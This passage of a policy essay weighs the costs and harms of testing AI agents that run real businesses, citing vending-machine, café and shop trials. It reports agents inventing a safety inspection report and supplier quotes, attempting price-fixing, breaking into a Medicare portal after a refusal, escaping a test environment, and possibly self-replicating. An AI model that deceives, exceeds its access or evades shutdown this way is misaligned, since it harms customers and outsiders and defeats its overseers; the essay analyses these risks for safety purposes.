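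Twenty runs would give a useful but imprecise answer. If the results of single runs have a standard deviation of about $40,000, the standard error is about $9,000 for the average of 20 runs and about $13,000 for the difference between the AI's average and the human teams' average. The test would detect a true gap of $35,000 about 80% of the time and a gap of $25,000 only about half the time. It would probably miss a gap of $5,000.

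The table gives a rough estimate of the cost for one AI system. The wages and fees are assumptions, and the lost capital is based on the assumption that the 40 businesses together lose a third of their money, as the models in the second Alpha Arena did.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 40 people for six months at $8,000 a month | $1.92 million |
| Lost capital | A third of $4 million | $1.33 million |
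| Bookkeeping and audit | $20,000 for each of 40 runs | $0.80 million |
| Organisers | Four people for 16 months at $12,000 a month | $0.77 million |
| Legal advice, insurance and checks on advertising | Fixed budget | $0.50 million |
| Computing for the AI | $100 a day for each of 20 runs | $0.36 million |
| Helpers for the AI | Ten hours a week per run at $40 an hour | $0.21 million |
| Total | | About $5.9 million |

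The work would take about 16 months: two to register the systems and recruit the teams, six to trade, six to wait for refunds and claims, and two to finish the audit. The organisers would need up to $8.6 million in hand, because all the capital has to be available at the start. Ten more runs pairing the same helpers with a much weaker model would add about $0.8 million and show how much of the profit came from the helpers.

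This test is expensive compared with a benchmark, but not compared with other tests of technology. DARPA paid the winner alone $4 million in its AI Cyber Challenge. Testing a second AI system would cost much less than testing the first, since it could share the human teams and most of the organisers' time.

A developer could still train a system on small businesses in general, and it might then do well in all four trades without being able to do a scientist's or a lawyer's work. The organisers could add unrelated jobs to the list, but the test would then become a version of Ng's. Rule-breaking would also remain hard to catch in time, because an auditor usually finds a misleading advertisement after some customers have paid.

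## Harms from testing in the live economy

Tests in real markets also harm people who never agreed to take part. Researchers can restart a simulated vending machine when it fails, and nobody has lost anything. A real shop has customers, suppliers, job applicants and competitors, most of whom don't know they are part of an experiment, and researchers can't undo what happens to them. If the AI cancels an order that a baker has already filled, the bread is wasted. A café that has to make a living may lose customers to an AI-run café whose owners can afford to lose their whole budget.

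When Suleyman proposed the million-dollar test in 2023, he wrote that having agents complete tasks in the world was "fraught with problems". He wanted "a conversation—and, likely, a pause" before anyone ran such a system live. He also wanted the test to serve as a warning that AI had entered a new phase. These aims are hard to reconcile, because the test can serve as a warning only if someone runs it. But a pause on the full version would still allow simulations and small trials, which can provide much of the same warning.

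More competent agents will not necessarily do less harm. An incompetent agent breaks promises and treats its staff badly, while a more competent one may lie to suppliers or fix prices because doing so is profitable. An agent that can earn enough to cover its own costs is a risk even if it has behaved well so far.

### Broken promises

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes what went wrong with the company's seven office vending machines, which had more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "happy hour" and offered a customer $50 of store credit for $1. A second customer talked the agent into giving him $50,000 of credit for $1,000. The agent then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit, which left him almost $49,000. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. By its own estimate, the agent had promised goods costing $493,345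 in return for $40. It asked Andon Labs for help and eventually cancelled the orders.

The users tried to fool the agents several times a day, and probably nobody was relying on getting a $1 Cybertruck. Ordinary customers would be more likely to believe a plausible promise and make plans around it.

Some of the agents' false statements could have done more damage. When a member of Andon Labs' staff asked for the latest monthly safety inspection report, an agent running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b supplied a link and a summary saying the wiring and fire suppression system were in order, but no such report existed. The same model invented a pricing team with four named members. Andon Labs finds it hard to tell deception from forgetfulness and thinks most false statements were unintentional, though a few looked deliberate. A landlord who relied on the false inspection summary would face the same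 risk whether or not the agent meant to deceive.

Human checks stopped the worst orders. After a customer pretended to have $1 million to spend on language-processing algorithms, one agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing them, but a human reviewer blocked it. Other users copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to agree to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody bought any laptops, because a person had to approve each purchase.

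The Stockholm café's agent, Mona, had more freedom to contact outsiders. It applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and they sent the sketch back for revision. When it made ordering mistakes, it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY". Willison (2026) objects that such experiments waste the time of people "who have not opted into the experiment". He also recalls that AI Village, a public experiment with AI agents, infuriated the programmer Rob Pike by sending him unsolicited thank-you messages.

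One unwanted email does little harm, but agents can send a great many. Willison wants a person to approve any action that affects outsiders. This would have stopped the emergency emails, but experimenters can approve an action without the consent of the people it affects. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team used dozens of accounts to post AI-written arguments on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, to test whether the arguments could change people's minds. The researchers reviewed the comments before posting them, but the forum's users didn't know they were research subjects.

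Consent also conflicts with accurate measurement. Hiding the AI behind an ordinary brand keeps curious customers from distorting its profits, but buyers then don't know about the experiment. That seems acceptable for someone buying a mug with a normal right to a refund. Job applicants and suppliers give the business much more of their time and may come to depend on it, so the organisers should tell them about the experiment at the start, even if this makes the results a little less realistic.

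### Working for an agent

Luna, the AI agent that runs Andon Market in San Francisco, told people that it was an AI "when directly asked, but didn't always lead with it", according to Andon Labs' website, which Good Morning America quotes. Luna also watches the shop through its security cameras. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an automatically written entry in a database of AI incidents, lists this as a privacy concern. Many human managers use cameras too, but an agent could review every shift in full.

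Luna's dismissal of the worker who kept arriving late was less harsh than the headlines suggested. Its own attendance policy required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days. Stan reports that Luna spent months giving warnings and arranging extra training. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was "really the right fit". That question was leading, so the episode shows little about what Luna would have done alone. The worker could also fairly complain that Luna had excused the lateness for weeks before enforcing the rule.

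When Andon Labs replayed the case with other models, the most advanced reached the same verdict and weaker ones were more hesitant. Lukas Petersson, the company's co-founder, told The Star that developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly. Luna's leniency therefore isn't a reliable guide to how future agents will treat staff.

*The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Mona messaged the baristas in Stockholm outside working hours, which is frowned on in Sweden. One of them, Kajetan Grzelczak, said the agent forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to buy supplies with his own money, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*. But in *Would you take orders from a chatbot?* (Farrant, 2026), he also called Mona "surprisingly a good boss" and said it gave him more freedom than managers at other cafés. Some workers strongly disliked the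 idea of an AI manager, and Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* quotes the words "nauseating and disgusting".

These workers have protections that an ordinary company might not provide. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs Luna's staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal rights. Mona offered a good salary, and Andon Labs says it would have intervened if the offer had been poor. The two shops therefore show what happens when an AI manages people whose wages are safe. If the business had to survive on its profits, as in the million-dollar test, the agent would have a reason to cut wages or hours, and staff would be much more exposed to the agent's mistakes.

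### Lying and fixing prices

Brooks reports that an agent in Andon Labs' vending simulation invented rival quotes to get lower prices from suppliers and promised customers refunds it never paid. An agent that owes 50 customers $4 each keeps $200 if none of them complains again. A human shopkeeper could do the same, but would risk a bad reputation or a guilty conscience. An agent instructed only to make a profit may treat the refund as an avoidable cost.

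The simulated agents also tried to fix prices. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, proposed a minimum price to its rivals and then undercut it. Agreements on minimum prices make customers pay more and are illegal in most countries. Not all cooperation between businesses is harmful, however. Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* describes agents that combined their orders to get bulk discounts from suppliers, which could make goods cheaper for everyone.

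Pricing programs can reach a similar result without exchanging messages. In a 2020 study, the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, then both gradually returned to the high price.

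Suppose two shops each make $50 a day at the high price. If one undercuts the other, it makes $80 that day. Its rival then cuts prices too, and both make $30 a day. The first shop has gained $30 once and loses $20 on each day of the price war, so a two-day war makes the cut unprofitable. Neither shop needs to propose keeping prices high, because each can learn from experience that cutting them doesn't pay.

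The programs in that study needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, far more than a real shop could provide. Language models need much less practice. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices in a similar market, and the agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went, though none of the wording asked them to collude.

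Both studies used simulated markets with few sellers, and high prices would be harder to maintain in a real market with dozens of competitors. The risk is greater in a contest where several copies of one model run shops in the same small market, since they may all reason alike. American law makes it hard to punish competitors who follow each other's prices without an agreement. The organisers would therefore have to compare prices with those in similar markets, because the agents' messages might contain no evidence of an agreement.

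### An agent that pays its own costs

An agent that can earn more than it costs to run no longer needs an owner's money. People normally stop a program by switching off its server or closing the account that pays for it. An agent with its own income could in principle rent another server and run a copy of itself there. Safety evaluators want to know whether a model can do this before anyone builds one that tries. A criminal could also run such an agent without making regular payments that investigators could trace.

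An agent that costs $100 a day to run and earns $150 would save $3,000 in 60 days, enough to run a copy for its first month. If every copy did equally well, there would be 64 agents after a year. In practice they would compete for the same customers, and banks and hosting companies could close their accounts. Luna's revenue in September did not even cover the cost of its tokens. But an agent that could reliably turn $100,000 into $1 million would have enough money to run many copies of itself.

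Evaluators usually test the abilities an agent would need to support itself separately. RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, covers obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's files and keeping the copy running. The best models at that time could do many of the steps but did not yet pose a credible threat of doing them all. AI has improved greatly since then, so that conclusion is out of date, but the method is still useful because evaluators never have to let an agent actually support itself.

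An agent with this ability won't necessarily use it against its owners. Andon Labs found that its vending agents often tried to reach new markets and attract more customers, as a good shopkeeper would. None refused maintenance or shutdown, and none tried to collect sensitive information about customers. One agent created a board of directors and made a trusted customer its chairman, giving away power. These results are reassuring about the models of 2025, but they are weak evidence about how a richer and more capable agent would behave with less supervision, because the machines made hardly any money and people watched them closely.

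Suleyman warned that an AI able to pass his test could also help win elections or break into a rival's computer systems. Passing wouldn't guarantee those abilities, since an agent might be very good at selling products and useless at hacking. But general planning ability would help with all of these tasks, so a pass by a general system should worry people more than a pass by a specialised retail system.

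### The Medicare breach

An agent may break into a computer even when its task has no profit target. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes how OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June 2026 the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

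The delay in reporting the breach was almost as serious as the breach itself. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the breach, following a review of billions of agent runs. It took another 29 days to email the government, and it used an inbox meant for tips from the public. Officials noticed the email the next day.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor. The incident shows that an agent with a harmless research task may try to get around a refusal, though it was not a test of running a business and can't show how often agents do this. An agent told to make $1 million would meet many more refusals, from banks, suppliers and websites. If its developer took 83 days to tell the people affected, a six-month trial would be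 nearly half over by then.

Keeping a test off the public internet doesn't remove this risk entirely. According to the law firm Sparke Helmore, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that another of its agents had broken out of an isolated test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Who is responsible

An AI agent can't own property or be sued, so the law generally treats its actions as those of whoever uses it. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna, the AI agent running the shop, claimed to have signed its lease, but that signing legally required a human notary. Most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which lets software form binding contracts that no person has reviewed. A company therefore usually can't get out of a bad deal by blaming its agent.

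Obvious mistakes are a partial exception. A court would be unlikely to make a shop hand over a Cybertruck for $1, because the buyer must have known the price was absurd. A customer who accepted a 20% discount would have a much stronger case. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had relied on wrong information about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

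The same principle covers staff. Andon Labs employs Luna's workers, so it owes their wages and would have to answer for an unfair dismissal or a discriminatory hiring decision. Emrah Karakaya, an economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked Brooks who would be to blame if one of Mona's customers got food poisoning. The customer would normally claim against the company that operates the café. It is much less settled whether that company could then recover the money from the model's developer, which would depend on their contract and on what caused the mistake.

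Criminal responsibility is harder to assign, because many crimes require that a person intended or knew about the act. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties for the Medicare breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). A government review recommended considering a new "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop a harmful AI model and don't take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. It also recommended considering a requirement to report AI safety incidents within a time limit. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027.

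The proposed offence is aimed at developers, so it might not cover someone who rents a model, gives it $100,000 and tells it to make money. A contest with many small entrants would also include people who couldn't pay for serious damage. The organisers should therefore accept legal responsibility for every business in the test and insure it, so that customers don't have to find out which entrant owned the business.

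### The case for small trials

Companies already sell agents that run parts of a business and have little reason to publish the agents' mistakes. A ban on public trials would leave those agents in use and remove one of the few sources of information about how they fail. Petersson told Good Morning America that Andon Labs runs its shop to measure these failures early, not to argue that AI should run every store.

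Small trials can expose faults while the losses are still small. The fake Slack profiles revealed that Andon Labs' software had shown the agents only users' names, a flaw the company could easily fix. A large company with the same flaw in its purchasing system might have lost hundreds of laptops. A less serious fault appeared in Anthropic's office shop, where the agent kept charging $3 for a Coke Zero even after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge beside the shop offered it free.

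Willison's demand for human approval seems right for messages to outsiders, and the organisers can still measure what the agent does. They can record and score the message it tries to send, then stop it. If the agent places a foolish order that would lose only its own business's money, the helpers should carry it out to keep the test fair. But they should block an order that would make a stranger work all night for nothing. The business will then do slightly better than it would have done alone, but readers will be able to see why in the log.

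A good record in a small trial is limited evidence of how an agent would behave in a large business. If an agent sends 1,000 messages without a serious lie, we can be 95% confident that its rate of serious lies is below about 0.3%, assuming later messages are similar. At that rate, 100,000 messages could include about 300 serious lies.

### Why a large prize would be worse

A $10 million prize for the first AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million unaided would reward developers for removing human approval and pursuing profit above everything else. It might also draw people and money into the field, as the DARPA races did, but the winning system would be easy to copy, and nobody could take the copies back.

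Disqualifying cheats would not be enough to deter deception. Suppose an honest agent has a 5% chance of winning and a deceptive one has a 10% chance. If the judges catch 20% of deceptive winners, deception still wins 8% of the time, so a developer who cares only about the prize should choose it. Honesty would be the better choice only if the judges caught more than half of all deceptive winners, and many customers would have lost money before the judges caught them.

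As supporters of a prize could point out, a large AI company wouldn't need $10 million to become interested in an agent that can multiply money by ten. The prize would matter more to hobbyists and small teams, who have fewer staff to watch an agent and less money to compensate its victims. It would be safer to pay people to find faults in business agents, much as DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge paid teams to find and repair software flaws.

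### Simulations, capped trials and open-ended trials

A capped trial limits the agent's money, time and powers, and requires human approval for any action that could seriously affect outsiders. In an open-ended trial, the agent can reinvest its profits, open new businesses and keep operating as long as it can pay its bills.

| | Simulation | Capped live trial | Open-ended live trial |
|---|---|---|---|
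| What it reveals | Planning, record-keeping, and whether the agent lies or colludes when this pays | How it deals with real customers, staff and unexpected events | Whether it can grow and support itself over years |
| What it misses | Anything the designers did not think of | Rare failures, and what the agent would do without approval | Little about the business, but causes are hard to separate |
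| Who pays for mistakes | The researchers | Mostly the organisers, but outsiders lose some time | Anyone who deals with the agent |
| Worst plausible result | The agent escapes onto the internet | A harmful act gets past the human checks | A self-supporting agent that its owners can't easily stop |

Simulations are the right place to look for fraud and price-fixing, because researchers can give an agent thousands of chances to cheat without harming anyone. But simulations are poor at showing how people will behave, as the forged board minutes in the newsroom trial demonstrated. An agent that repeatedly cheats simulated suppliers should not deal with real ones, so a capped trial should come only after the agent has passed tests in simulation.

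The cap has to cover the agent's promises as well as its spending. The happy-hour agent had only about $1,000 in its account when it gave away $50,000 of credit, so a spending limit alone would not have protected the customers. The organisers should limit the total value of unfilled orders, credit and contracts, and keep enough money to honour them all. They also need to be able to stop the agent within minutes and, within days, to tell anyone it has harmed.

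An open-ended trial would mainly add information about how an agent grows and supports itself. Evaluators can already study much of this by testing the required abilities separately, without giving an agent a permanent income. Until they can reliably detect deception and shut down an agent that has its own money, the extra knowledge doesn't seem worth the risk to people who never agreed to it.
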